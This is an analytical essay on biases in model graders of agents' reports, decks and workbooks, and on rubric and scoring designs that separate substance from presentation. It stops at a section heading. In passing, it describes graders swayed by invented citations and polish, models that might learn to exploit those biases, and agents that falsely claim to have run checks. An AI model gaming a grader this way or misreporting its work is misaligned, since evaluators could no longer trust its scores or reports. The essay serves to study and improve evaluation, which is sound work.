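Graders that see files as images may also be swayed by highlighting. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) turned written evidence into images and measured how much models relied on it. Colouring all the text or the whole background made little difference, but highlighting only the words that contained the answer had a much larger effect. The models were answering questions, not grading, but a grader might likewise give extra weight to a claim in a coloured box on a slide.

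### The 2024 experiments

Ye and colleagues also altered one answer in a pair and checked whether the judge changed its choice. To test verbosity, they had a language model lengthen one answer to each of 500 maths and science questions without improving it. To test authority, they added an invented citation to one answer in each of 150 pairs from preference datasets. They also repeated each comparison without altering anything, because judges sometimes change their choice anyway. The table shows how often each judge changed its choice.

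| Judge | Longer answer | Same pair, unaltered | Fake citation | Same pair, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10.0% | 0.2% | 33.8% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 8.5% | 1.0% | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 0.2% | 21.3% | 7.5% |
| GLM-4 | 11.3% | 3.0% | 20.4% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 4.8% | 0.1% | 13.5% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2 | 11.6% | 0.6% | 22.1% | 9.6% |

Fake citations changed about a quarter more of ChatGPT's choices than repetition alone did, but they made almost no difference to GPT-4-Turbo. Invented books and quotations had more influence than invented web addresses. The two answers in the citation test were usually closer in quality, so choices were easier to change, and the results don't establish that citations matter more than length. Some changes also went against the altered answer because some judges penalized padding.

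In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares models' answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. They asked each judge for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with models' overall scores was 0.999 for style, 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. This doesn't establish that style drove the verdicts, because a judge that rated an answer highly for some other reason may have marked its style up too.

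In their second, more informative experiment, they rewrote all of the highest-scoring model's answers, changing them in one way at a time. The model lost 13% of its score when they made one important fact wrong, and 63% when they compressed the answers, although the rewriting instructions said to keep every factual claim. It lost 96% when they made the tone sarcastic.

The comparison is less damning than it looks because the changes were not equally large. One false fact leaves most of an answer intact, while an "obnoxious and irritating" tone affects every sentence. The judge, GPT-4o mini, may also have missed many of the false facts. If so, a more capable judge or better evidence would help, but telling the judge to give accuracy more weight would achieve little.

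### Do newer graders still do this?

*Judging the Judges* also tested five model judges on its pairs of matching Markdown and prose answers. Four of these judges are newer than those in the experiments above. The first column of figures below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose Markdown minus the share in which it chose prose. The second is the same difference for an answer padded to about 2.8 times its original length.

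The last column gives the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers. The figures come from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026).

| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for padding | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
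| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.0031 |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown. On the 30 pairs that human annotators also saw, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for the two annotators and 53% for GPT-4o. The human sample is tiny, but readability alone is unlikely to explain a gap of up to 40 points.

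The results on length seem to conflict. Three of the judges favoured padding, yet length had almost no correlation with the same judges' verdicts on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues found the same for all 21 judges they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with no correlation above 0.011.

The most likely explanation is the choice of pairs. Ordinary answers differ in substance, so a judge can choose between them on that basis, whereas a padded answer and its original differ in little except length. The correlation could also be near zero because opposite effects cancel out, if judges reward length when it adds detail and penalise it when it doesn't. All five judges in *Judging the Judges* usually chose a complete answer over a truncated copy, so they can recognise useful length. Length therefore probably decides few ordinary comparisons but may still decide close ones. Norman and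 colleagues caution that they used a single set of grading instructions, and they did not measure the effect of formatting.

Newer judges are also much better at recognising correct answers. On JudgeBench, whose 350 comparisons have objectively correct labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the label 96.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o. Format should therefore influence a judge's grades less when the judge can work out the answer itself, but this improvement helps less when the answer depends on records the judge hasn't seen.

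Citations still appear to affect model judges more than people. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, with verdicts from researchers and four open-weight models. They estimated each feature's effect while holding constant the other features, including length and amount of unique content. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of sources cited raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with the researchers and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the models. Only the researchers could open the sources.

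Hou and colleagues also found, however, that an increase of the same size in the total number of citations lowered an answer's chance of being chosen, by 3.5 points with people and by 12.8 points with Skywork, a model trained specifically to judge. Two of the other models, Gemma and Qwen, strongly favoured longer answers, while people showed no significant preference. Adding a sentence to the prompt to counter length bias changed at most 3% of each model's choices.

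### Graders and agents' work

Most of this evidence comes from short answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists seven existing tests of model judges, with average output lengths between 94 and 446 tokens. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) points out that auditing an agent's report is a different job, because the judge has to read a long document, inspect many files and decide whether they support particular statements.

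Chen and colleagues built a test with outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens, including 640 research reports in Word format. On these reports, GPT-5.2 matched the experts' preferences in 36% of comparisons without a rubric and 44% with one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched them in 44% and 57%. Three of these figures are below 50%, partly because the judge scored each report separately, and giving two reports the same score counted as an error unless the experts had also tied them. The results show that good performance on short answers may not carry over to long reports, but they don't show that format caused the errors.

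Format seems to be a minor cause of grading error in at least one set of agents' reports. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) examined 52 cases in which at least two of three judges had picked the wrong report. They attributed four to structure or length and four to missing or invented sources that the judge had overlooked. In 33 cases, the judges, which had no rubric, had used criteria that the benchmark's rubric didn't reward. Correcting for format would not fix those 33 errors, which are mostly a problem with the grading standard.

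These figures may understate the effect of presentation, for two reasons. The researchers matched the reports to within 10% in length, so length had little chance to matter. They also describe judges being impressed by dense tables and numbers without checking whether the data was right or traceable, and some of those cases could fall under the wrong-criteria label. Removing web addresses from the reports barely changed the accuracy of the language-model judges, so links alone probably weren't what impressed them.

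Model graders may also be better at judging what is visible on the page than what takes expertise to assess. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) compares a model judge with a patent attorney on drafts written by agents. Their scores correlated at 0.717 overall, and most strongly on the quality of the figures. The correlation was only 0.103 on the strength of the claims, the part of a patent that defines what it protects. However, the judge and the attorney gave similar claim scores on average, so the correlation may be low because those scores varied too little. The study also used only one attorney.

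*UniPPTBench* (2026) provides a more controlled test. Researchers altered slide decks made by Manus, a general-purpose agent, and had a model score both versions. For decks based on several sources, the average score for general qualities such as engagement, content accuracy and visual consistency fell by only 0.23%, while the score for covering the sources fell by 11.75%. For decks based on text and images, the general score fell by 5.76%, while the score for whether the figures supported the claims fell by 35.77%. Scoring only the general qualities would have missed much of the damage, even though they included content accuracy.

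*BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal problems, reports that GPT-5.4-mini graded well enough to stand in for a human reviewer on answers written by people, but not on answers written by models. Its scores for whether the result was correct had a correlation with human scores of 0.76 on the human-written answers and 0.62 on the model-written ones. One possible reason is that clumsy human answers often contain weak reasoning too, while model-written answers tend to be fluent whether they are right or wrong.

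Graders may also overlook fluent text that says little. Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DOGBENCH*, had agents update the documentation of open-source software and scored the results with detailed rubrics. When they gave a judge a general instruction to identify coherent prose with little information, it flagged 3.2% of submissions. When they then listed specific patterns, including redundant paraphrases, unnecessary explanations, too many bulleted lists and heavy use of em dashes, and told the judge to flag any submission with at least two, it flagged 7.6%.

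The increase suggests the judge had missed some empty prose the first time, but people did not label the submissions, so nobody knows the true rate. Some of the extra flags may be false alarms, since a useful page can contain many lists and em dashes. In a separate check of 330 rubric criteria, the scoring model agreed with the human verdict on 93.9%. A grader can therefore apply each criterion well and still give a padded page full marks if the rubric has no criterion for padding.

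### Why rankings may survive

Remeli and Hardt (*Correct Looks Better*, 2026) give the strongest reason to worry less about how format affects model graders. They took five benchmarks with known answers, covering exam questions, school maths, reasoning puzzles and short factual questions. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers. A judge that had no answer key then saw two answers to the same question and chose the one it was more confident was right.

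Remeli and Hardt turned these choices into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model i beats model j is:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

Here θ is a model's strength. Two equally strong models each win half the time, and a model that is stronger by 1 wins about 73% of the time.

The main judge, a small open-weight model called gpt-oss-20b, ranked models by comparing their answers. On four benchmarks, its ranking had a correlation above 0.9 with the ranking by accuracy, and only 6% to 9% of pairs of models were in the wrong order. On the fifth, SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, the judge could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself, but comparing answers still produced a useful ranking, with 20% of pairs in the wrong order. When it marked each answer right or wrong separately, the error rose to 38%.

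Remeli and Hardt then adjusted for length, headers, bold text, lists, and whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. The rankings changed only slightly. This is surprising because in almost 60% of pairs both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge could not choose between them on correctness. Even when the researchers used just those pairs, rank agreement fell only from 0.80 to 0.68, as measured by Kendall's tau (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than random).

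Part of the reason was what they call echo, in which a model gives its final answer and then keeps writing, repeating itself or inventing new questions. Answers with echo were more often wrong, so a judge that penalised echo would tend to favour the more accurate model even when both answers were right.

To test whether echo itself affected the verdicts, Remeli and Hardt added it to clean answers in 500 pairs and used OpenAI's o3 as the judge. Without echo, the judge chose the first answer 65% of the time. That fell to 29% when they added echo to the first answer and rose to 81% when they added it to the second. In 108 pairs with exactly one right answer, the difference between the two echo conditions was 7 points instead of 52, and a 7-point difference could be chance. In this experiment, presentation worked as a tie-breaker and did not override correctness.

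### How far this applies to workbooks and decks

Remeli and Hardt's result is good evidence that a biased grader can still rank models well on short questions. It may not apply to workbooks and decks, which contain many claims, often have no single right answer, and may require other files to check. Their judge was also asked only about correctness, while graders of agents' work often have to judge overall quality. Remeli and Hardt leave open whether their finding holds where there is no known answer.

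SimpleQA may be the closest of the five benchmarks to the March request. Its judges often couldn't work out the facts, much like a grader that sees the March deck without the stock records. Two other weak judges ranked models poorly on SimpleQA, with a tau of 0.16 for Phi-4 and 0.24 for Gemma 3 27B.

The ranking also held up because the surface cue favoured the more accurate models. Suppose agent A is right on 70% of tasks and agent B on 60%, and their errors are independent. Only A is right on 28% of tasks, only B is right on 18%, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 54%. If the grader always picks the right answer when only one agent has it, and splits the ties evenly, A wins 28 + 27 = 55% of comparisons. If B makes better-looking slides and wins 60% of the ties, A wins only 28 + 21.6 = 49.6% and drops to second place. A slight preference for B's slides is therefore enough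 to cancel a ten-point lead in accuracy, even though the grader never prefers a wrong answer to a right one.

The more accurate agent is sometimes not the more polished one, as with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in GDPval. Remeli and Hardt's candidates, by contrast, ranged from the tiny Gemma 3 1B to Claude Opus 4, and style is less likely to reverse a wide gap in ability than the small gaps between leading agents. Remeli and Hardt also did not test models trained to win comparisons, which might learn to exploit a grader's biases.

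A grader can also produce a good ranking while misjudging individual outputs, because the ranking averages thousands of verdicts and mistakes can cancel out. A good ranking is therefore little help to the shop's owner, who acts on a single answer, or to a safety evaluator who needs to know whether one answer is dangerous.

Running the grader again won't necessarily reveal the mistake either, because a grader that always prefers the polished deck would give consistent verdicts. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had reliability above 0.95 across repeated runs, even though both clearly favoured answers in one position.

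## Scoring substance and presentation separately

A grader's preference for tidy slides affects the score less if the scoring rules limit how many points presentation can add. The evaluator can write substance criteria that an output in any format could meet, score presentation separately, and decide in advance how far good presentation can make up for weak substance.

### Criteria that any format can meet

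Suppose the evaluator had a good slide deck in mind when writing the rubric for the March request, and included the criterion "Slide 3 shows the cause." The two-sentence message fails because it has no slides, although it names the cause. The deck might pass by blaming website visitors on its third slide, since the criterion doesn't give the right answer. Both problems disappear if the criterion is a claim that the deliverable must establish. Most criteria about form allow a similar rewrite:

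| Tied to one format | Open to any format |
|---|---|
| Slide 3 shows the cause | States that sales fell mainly because the coffee grinder was out of stock |
| Includes a chart of grinder sales | Makes clear, in a chart, table or sentence, that grinder sales stopped for about two weeks |
| Gives the March total in cell B14 | Gives the March total to within 1%, anywhere in the deliverable |
| Opens with an executive summary | Lets the owner find the main conclusion within a minute |

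*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calls a rubric "misaligned or rigid" if it imposes narrow requirements that the prompt neither states nor reasonably implies. A format criterion is therefore fair when the request calls for that format. If the owner had said the figures would need correcting later, the evaluator could reasonably require totals that update automatically, even though a chat message could not meet that criterion.

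Each criterion should also contain everything the grader needs. *Rubricon* (2026), which generates rubrics automatically, assumes the grader sees only the output and one criterion at a time. Its guidelines reject "States that the P/E is equivalent to 22.2x" because the criterion omits the company and year of the price-to-earnings ratio. "States the correct cause" has a similar fault, because a grader without the stock records can only judge whether the stated cause sounds plausible.

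An atomic criterion tests one thing. "Names the grinder and the dates in a clear chart" tests three, so the message would get no credit for naming the grinder and the dates because it has no chart. Splitting the criterion lets a grader mark down the presentation and still give credit for the substance.

A response can meet some criteria just by leaving things out. In *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of questions about professional workbooks, some criteria are conditional, such as one that requires the right details for any tenancy the response lists. Others prohibit plausible errors. An empty response would satisfy both kinds, so every rubric also has at least one criterion that requires some content.

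Code-based checks need the same protection. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EVOCOWORK*, tested the checks for their 240 office tasks by submitting empty outputs. The checks returned the expected zero for all the presentation tasks but for only 45% of the spreadsheet tasks. On the remaining spreadsheet tasks, some checks gave credit even though there was no valid file, and some gave scores below zero because of penalties.

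### A rubric for the March request

Here is a short substance rubric for the March request, assuming that the owner wants a comparison with February:

| Criterion | Points | Message | Workbook | Deck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that sales fell mainly because the coffee grinder was out of stock | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Says when it was out of stock (9 to 24 March, give or take a day) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
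| Includes figures showing that grinder sales stopped | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Makes no false claim about why sales fell | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The ten-point rubric at the start scored the deck above the message because it gave only four points to the cause, which was all the owner had asked for. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a method for writing rubrics for financial research, would have caught this because it checks that the content the user requested carries most of the points and that a concise correct answer earns credit.

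If the evaluator also accepts a comparison with last March, the rubric needs a second set of answers for that comparison, with the unrepeated promotion given as the cause. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research reports on everyday and financial questions, instead tests whether a recommendation satisfies the user's constraints, so different recommendations can pass.

Presentation criteria should also apply to any format. The evaluator might ask whether the output opens and is legible, whether the owner can find the main conclusion within a minute, and whether the layout suits the amount of information. The message passes all three, because two sentences need no headings or charts. The deck also passes all three, although its conclusion is wrong. The workbook fails the second because it has no conclusion. A grader asked which output looks most professional would probably still choose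 the deck, but that question is about polish, not whether the owner can use the output.

### Turning verdicts into a score

Let gⱼ be 1 if the output meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and let wⱼ be the points for that criterion. The evaluator can also make some criteria blocking, which means that failing any of them reduces the whole score to zero. If B is the set of blocking criteria:

Score = (∏ gⱼ over the criteria in B) × (Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ)

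With no blocking criteria, this is an ordinary weighted sum. If every criterion is blocking, it becomes all-pass scoring, in which an output gets full marks or nothing. The rules give very different results on the March rubric:

| Rule | Message | Workbook | Deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| A false claim about the cause is blocking | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Naming the right cause is also blocking | 80% | 0% | 0% |
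| All-pass | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A blocking criterion doesn't change the deck's score here because the deck already has no points. Under the original rubric, if naming the right cause were a blocking criterion, the deck would get zero instead of six points and the message would keep its four. Blocking criteria therefore protect against badly chosen weights, at least when the evaluator has identified the error that matters.

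Weighted sums give credit for useful partial work, but a wrong conclusion loses only the points assigned to it. If the criteria all have equal weight, the number of criteria about a topic implicitly sets that topic's weight. An evaluator who writes eight criteria about layout and two about the cause has made layout worth 80% of the score.

All-pass scoring keeps a polished wrong answer from passing, but it can also fail a plain correct one. For example, a message with the right answer gets zero if it lacks required supporting figures. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a legal task with 57 criteria covering nine issues planted in the documents. Under all-pass scoring, a memo that finds eight of the issues gets zero, the same score as one that finds none.

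Long rubrics make this much harsher. A typical Harvey LAB-AA rubric has 55 criteria. If an agent had a 94.4% chance of meeting each one and its misses were independent, it would meet all 55 only about 4% of the time (0.944⁵⁵ ≈ 0.04). OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 meets 94.4% of the criteria, and its headline score is 20.8%, well above 4%, so its misses must cluster in some tasks.

Reporting a second number recovers some of the lost information. *GDP.pdf* (2026) ranks models by the share of tasks on which they meet every criterion and also reports the average share of criteria met. For Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis reports how the score would change if it allowed one or two missed criteria. It counts misses instead of using a percentage because the rubrics vary so much in length.

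### Choosing what should be blocking

A blocking criterion should describe a fault that would make the requester reject the work, whatever its other qualities. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, on the first version of the coding benchmark, defines blockers as problems a project maintainer would treat as hard stops in a code review. FrontierCode 2.0 keeps them, and in Artificial Analysis' version, a code change that fails any blocking check scores zero. Any other change gets a weighted score across the rubric, unless the agent looked up the solution.

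*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) applies blocking criteria to tasks that leave the form of the output more open. Its 60 software tasks are deliberately underspecified, and the right response may be a code change, a review, a rollout plan or an explanation of why the obvious fix would cause a bigger problem. The rubrics sort criteria by severity, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the top two levels.

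Of the 374 blocking criteria, 54% are not about whether the code works. These include 66 of the 90 criteria on truthful reporting, so an agent can fail for claiming to have run a check that it never ran. That seems right for open-format tasks, where a confident report may be all the user reads. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2% of its attempts.

sudo L7 doesn't give its model grader the severity of each criterion. The grader returns a verdict on each one, and software applies the severity levels afterwards. This keeps the grader from being more lenient on a criterion because of its high severity. It also lets the evaluator try several scoring rules on the same verdicts and see whether the ranking changes.

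Blocking criteria can bring back the problem of hidden requirements. Heiner and colleagues note that FrontierCode 2.0 puts more weight on requirements that agents should infer from the instructions and the existing code. Good engineers make such inferences, but an evaluator should check that several experts would infer a requirement before making it blocking. Otherwise the agent may get zero for failing to guess it.

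When the deliverable is a changed system, a blocking criterion can check for damage. AutomationBench-AA, which tests agents in simulated business apps, has guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. An agent that breaks one gets zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it completed. An agent that does nothing breaks no guardrails but still gets zero because it completes no objectives.

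### Harvey LAB-AA's rule on hallucinations

Harvey LAB-AA gives a task a score of zero if the answer contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Harvey's studies had found that hallucinations were a main reason legal experts preferred one thorough answer to another. To find hallucinations, one model lists possible false statements and quotations, and a second model checks each against the source documents and confirms or dismisses it. The check covers facts about the case, but not whether the agent described the law correctly.

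The results for three systems show how much the rule can matter. The figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*.

| System | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

Ranking by criteria met would reverse the order of these three systems. The hallucination rule is probably the main reason, though the headline score also depends on whether a system's missed criteria cluster in a few tasks or spread across many. Avoiding hallucinations isn't enough for a high score. GPT-6 Astra averaged only 0.03 hallucinations per task, but it met 90.6% of the criteria and scored 8.6%.

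The March deck would probably get zero under this rule, because the website statistics contradict its claim that visitor numbers fell. The rule would not affect the workbook's score, because the workbook contains no false claims.

A rule like this favours short outputs, because every extra claim is another chance to make a mistake. If each claim has a 1% chance of being a material hallucination, an output with 10 claims has about a 10% chance of scoring zero, and one with 100 claims has a 63% chance. The long rubrics in Harvey LAB-AA counteract this, because an agent that says little will miss criteria, but a four-line rubric won't. Grading errors also matter more under the rule, because one wrongly upheld flag sets the whole task's score to zero.

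### How much substance polish can buy

EvoCowork (the benchmark that Liu, Chen and colleagues built) combines the two kinds of score with fixed weights. On tasks where the evaluators judge the look of slides or PDFs:

Score = 0.7 × checked content + 0.3 × visual quality

Code produces the content score by checking facts, formulas, consistency between files, and whether the user can edit tables and charts. A model scores visual quality, including spacing, balance and hierarchy. Document and spreadsheet tasks use only the code checks. Liu and colleagues also keep the two scores separate, so readers can recombine them.

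A 70% weight sounds like enough to put substance first, but it may not be. Suppose output A scores 60 for substance and 95 for presentation, and output B scores 75 and 55:

- A: 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 95 = 70.5
- B: 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 55 = 69.0

A wins even though B is 15 points better on substance. With these weights, 7 points of presentation offset 3 points of substance, so A's 40-point lead in presentation can offset a deficit of up to 17 points in substance.

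A minimum substance score can change which output wins. If any output below 70 on substance gets zero, A scores 0 and B wins with 69.0, but a minimum of 50 would leave A ahead. The evaluator should therefore set the minimum before seeing any scores, based on what the requester could use. It should apply to each output rather than to a system's average, because a good average can hide some useless outputs. The drawback is that an output scoring 69 for substance gets nothing, while one scoring 71 gets full credit for its presentation.

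A softer cap avoids the sudden drop of a hard cutoff but gives less protection against polished wrong answers. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) instructs its judge to normally score correctness below 40 if a central claim is materially wrong, however polished the response. With 70/30 weights, a wrong answer with 39 for substance and 100 for presentation would still score 57.3, slightly more than the 57.0 for a partly right answer with 60 and 50.

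The stated weights can also mislead readers about what decides a ranking. Suppose the leading agents all score between 70 and 75 for substance but between 50 and 95 for presentation. Differences in substance then change the combined score by at most 3.5 points, while differences in presentation can change it by up to 13.5. The ranking will mostly reflect presentation, even though its weight is only 30%. This will likely become more common as agents get better at the substance of a benchmark's tasks.

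Scores also contain grading error. When three people rated each of 60 EvoCowork presentation outputs, the benchmark's scores differed from the human consensus by 9.6 points on average, so A's 1.5-point lead over B on a single task means very little. Averaging over many tasks would reduce random errors, but not a consistent bias towards one style.

### Three scores in AA-Briefcase

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* scores agents' work in three separate ways. Pass/fail rubric checks cover whether the agent followed instructions, found requirements hidden in the source files, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. The benchmark also compares outputs in pairs, once on how thorough and rigorous the analysis is and once on how professional the output looks. Artificial Analysis turns the rubric results into simulated matches and combines all three scores into one rating.

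The separate scores are more informative than the combined rating. In November 2026 Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest combined rating at 1811, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 1796. A buyer can't tell from those two numbers alone whether Sonnet found more right answers or made better-looking documents. Artificial Analysis doesn't state fixed weights like EvoCowork's, so it is also hard to work out how large a gap in presentation a given lead in rubric score can offset.

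Scores with different names can still measure the same thing. A judge might find the March deck more thorough than the message because the deck has twelve slides, and so give it a higher score for analytical quality as well as presentation. When Feuer and colleagues asked judges for separate verdicts, the style scores correlated almost perfectly with the overall scores.

Presentation can even affect the rubric checks. The AA-Briefcase rubric grader doesn't receive the sources an output cites, and is instructed to judge citations by whether they are present, specific and well formed. An invented citation in the right style could therefore pass. Harvey LAB-AA's check against the source documents should catch many such errors.

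To score substance and presentation separately, the evaluator has to sort the criteria by what they measure, whichever tool does the grading. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) keeps one score from code and another from a model judge, but both mainly measure substance, because the code checks exact values and the judge assesses the quality of the content. In EvoCowork, the code-based score also includes some things that are partly presentation, such as editable tables.

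### GDPval's points for formatting

GDPval's public rubrics mix substance and presentation in a single list. The rubric for the auditor's task gives five points for overall formatting and style but doesn't define good formatting, so two graders could disagree about those points without either being wrong.

Another criterion in the same rubric is a better model because it rewards presentation that helps the reader and leaves the method to the agent. The agent must make large percentage changes easy to identify, but can use a flag, a note or conditional formatting to do so.

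One rubric can't show how common general style points are across the 220 public tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues released each criterion with its point value, so an evaluator can label each one as substance, presentation or a stated requirement and add up the points in each group. The shares for individual tasks matter as well as the average, because a few tasks that give many points for style could decide a close comparison. This would not affect GDPval's main results, which come from experts' pairwise comparisons rather than rubric points.

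### Whether presentation should count in the main score

The case for counting presentation is that readers have to be able to use the deliverable, so a score that ignores illegible text or a hard-to-find conclusion would overstate how useful the agent is. Developers also tend to improve whatever the main score measures, so leaving presentation out may produce agents that are accurate but tiresome to use.

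There is a case for reporting presentation separately from the main score, because some readers need it more than others. Separate scores let readers choose their own weights instead of accepting the evaluator's. Graders also notice polish more easily than a misidentified cause, so a combined score may include a measure of presentation that is more reliable than the measure of substance but less important.

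For open-format tasks, I think the best default is to include basic usability in the main score and report polish separately. An output that the owner can't open or read should fail, just as one that identifies the wrong cause should. Once an output is usable, better fonts and colours should not make up for weaker analysis. If the request calls for a finished product, such as slides for investors, the evaluator can add specific presentation criteria to the main rubric and require a minimum score for substance.

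## Testing a grader for format sensitivity

Format sensitivity depends on the model, its instructions, the rendering and the kind of work, so findings about other graders are a poor guide to a particular one. An evaluator can measure it directly with two tests. A twin test changes the presentation but not the substance, so the verdict should stay the same. In a planted-error test, the evaluator damages the substance without altering the presentation, and the verdict should change. A grader needs to pass both, since one that gave every output the same score would do perfectly on the twin test.

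### The twin test

The evaluator starts with real deliverables like those the grader will see, including some bad ones, and makes a second version of each that differs only in presentation. For the March request, the evaluator could put the message's two sentences on a slide with a title and a theme, and remove the colours and borders from the workbook. The grader judges both versions under the same instructions and rendering as in the real evaluation. If the grader will compare outputs in pairs, the more formatted version should come first in half of the pairs. If it will score outputs one at a time, it should score each version in a separate session, because a grader that sees both together may notice that they have the same content.

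Suppose the grader compares 200 pairs, declares no ties and prefers the formatted twin in 124, or 62%. A grader with no preference would choose it 50% of the time on average, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The result is about 3.4 standard errors above 50%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries. The 95% interval for the true preference rate runs from about 55% to 69%.

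Smaller preferences take more pairs to detect. The evaluator needs nearly 800 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55%.

The evaluator should also report the tie rate. If the grader had called 150 of the 200 pairs ties and preferred the formatted twin in 31 of the other 50, the formatted twin's share of decided pairs would still be 62%, but format would have affected far fewer verdicts.

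Researchers have published several ways to build such tests. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from the research organisation RAND that makes altered copies of outputs and checks a grader's verdicts on them. Some copies differ only in blank lines, extra spaces or indentation, while others change the wording or length but keep the meaning. Four models graded student essays and responses to harmful requests, and on both sets the models' own average scores were lowest on the layout-only tests.

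That is a surprising result for such trivial changes, but each test used only about ten samples, so one verdict could move a grader's score by ten points. The scores also measure whether the grader gave the expected mark, so a grader that always marked an essay one point too low would fail even if layout didn't affect its marks. Comparing each verdict with the grader's own verdict on the original avoids this problem.

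Other tests show that the evaluator has to control for answer length and order. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) starts from 500 pairs of answers for each bias it studies, including a preference for attractive formatting, and controls for length so that a preference for long answers does not affect the results. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) compares a plain answer with the same answer preceded by a bullet point, and finds that the measured preference depends on the answer's length. Results from three-word answers are therefore weak evidence about how a grader would treat a twelve-slide deck. The test also always shows the two versions in the same order, so a preference for one position could look like a preference for one format.

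### Checking that the twins match

If the formatted twin also contains an extra fact, the grader may be right to prefer it. The safest changes are ones that a program can make without touching the words or numbers, such as removing colours or changing fonts. Moving content from a message to a deck takes more care, and the evaluator can check it in three steps:

- Before the rewrite, list every claim, figure, date and caveat in the original. Afterwards, confirm that each one is in both versions and that neither has anything new.
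- Compare all the numbers with a program and, for workbooks, the formulas too.
- Give the versions to different people and ask them the same questions, such as "Why did sales fall?" and "How sure is the writer?"

The last question can reveal changes in emphasis. A slide title that reads "Grinder stock-out caused the fall" sounds more certain than a sentence that calls the stock-out the likely cause, even if the word "likely" appears in small print below the title. The evaluator also has to decide whether making the conclusion easier to find should affect the grade. If it should, pairs that differ in this way don't belong in a test of unwanted format sensitivity.

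A model can write the twins, but a person should review them. Dev and colleagues had one model make the changes and another check them. Human reviewers then found that the altered essays and short responses needed no edits, but they had to edit 14 of the 16 records of agents' work that had been altered to break a rule. Reviewers should spend most of their time on long, connected work, because it is harder to change in only one respect.

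### Repeating the test with no change

Graders sometimes give different verdicts on the same file. Suppose a pass/fail grader marks 200 files twice, with no changes to the files, and changes its verdict on 12 (6%). If it changes its verdict on 30 (15%) when the second copy is reformatted, the formatting accounts for about 9 of those 15 percentage points. An evaluator who hadn't regraded the unchanged files would attribute all 15 to formatting.

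Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ACE*, used this kind of control for an agent that edits slide decks. The agent revises its work if a model grader gives it a low score for following instructions. On the 18 tasks where the agent revised its deck, the grader's scores rose by an average of 0.94 points on a scale that goes up to 5. On the other 35 tasks, the agent stopped after its first attempt, so the decks graded before and after were identical. The same grader still scored the second copy 0.14 points higher on average, and two other models' scores rose by 0.03 and 0.17. The improvement from revision was much larger than this noise, but an improvement of 0.15 would not have been.

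Averages can also hide noise, because rises and falls cancel out, so the evaluator should count how many verdicts changed as well.

Grading the same input twice may understate a grader's instability if the software always returns the same verdict for identical inputs. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) instead makes tiny changes to the prompt, such as a typo, a line break or a synonym. If those changes move the scores about as much as a new slide theme does, the grader is unstable in general rather than especially sensitive to format.

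### The planted-error test

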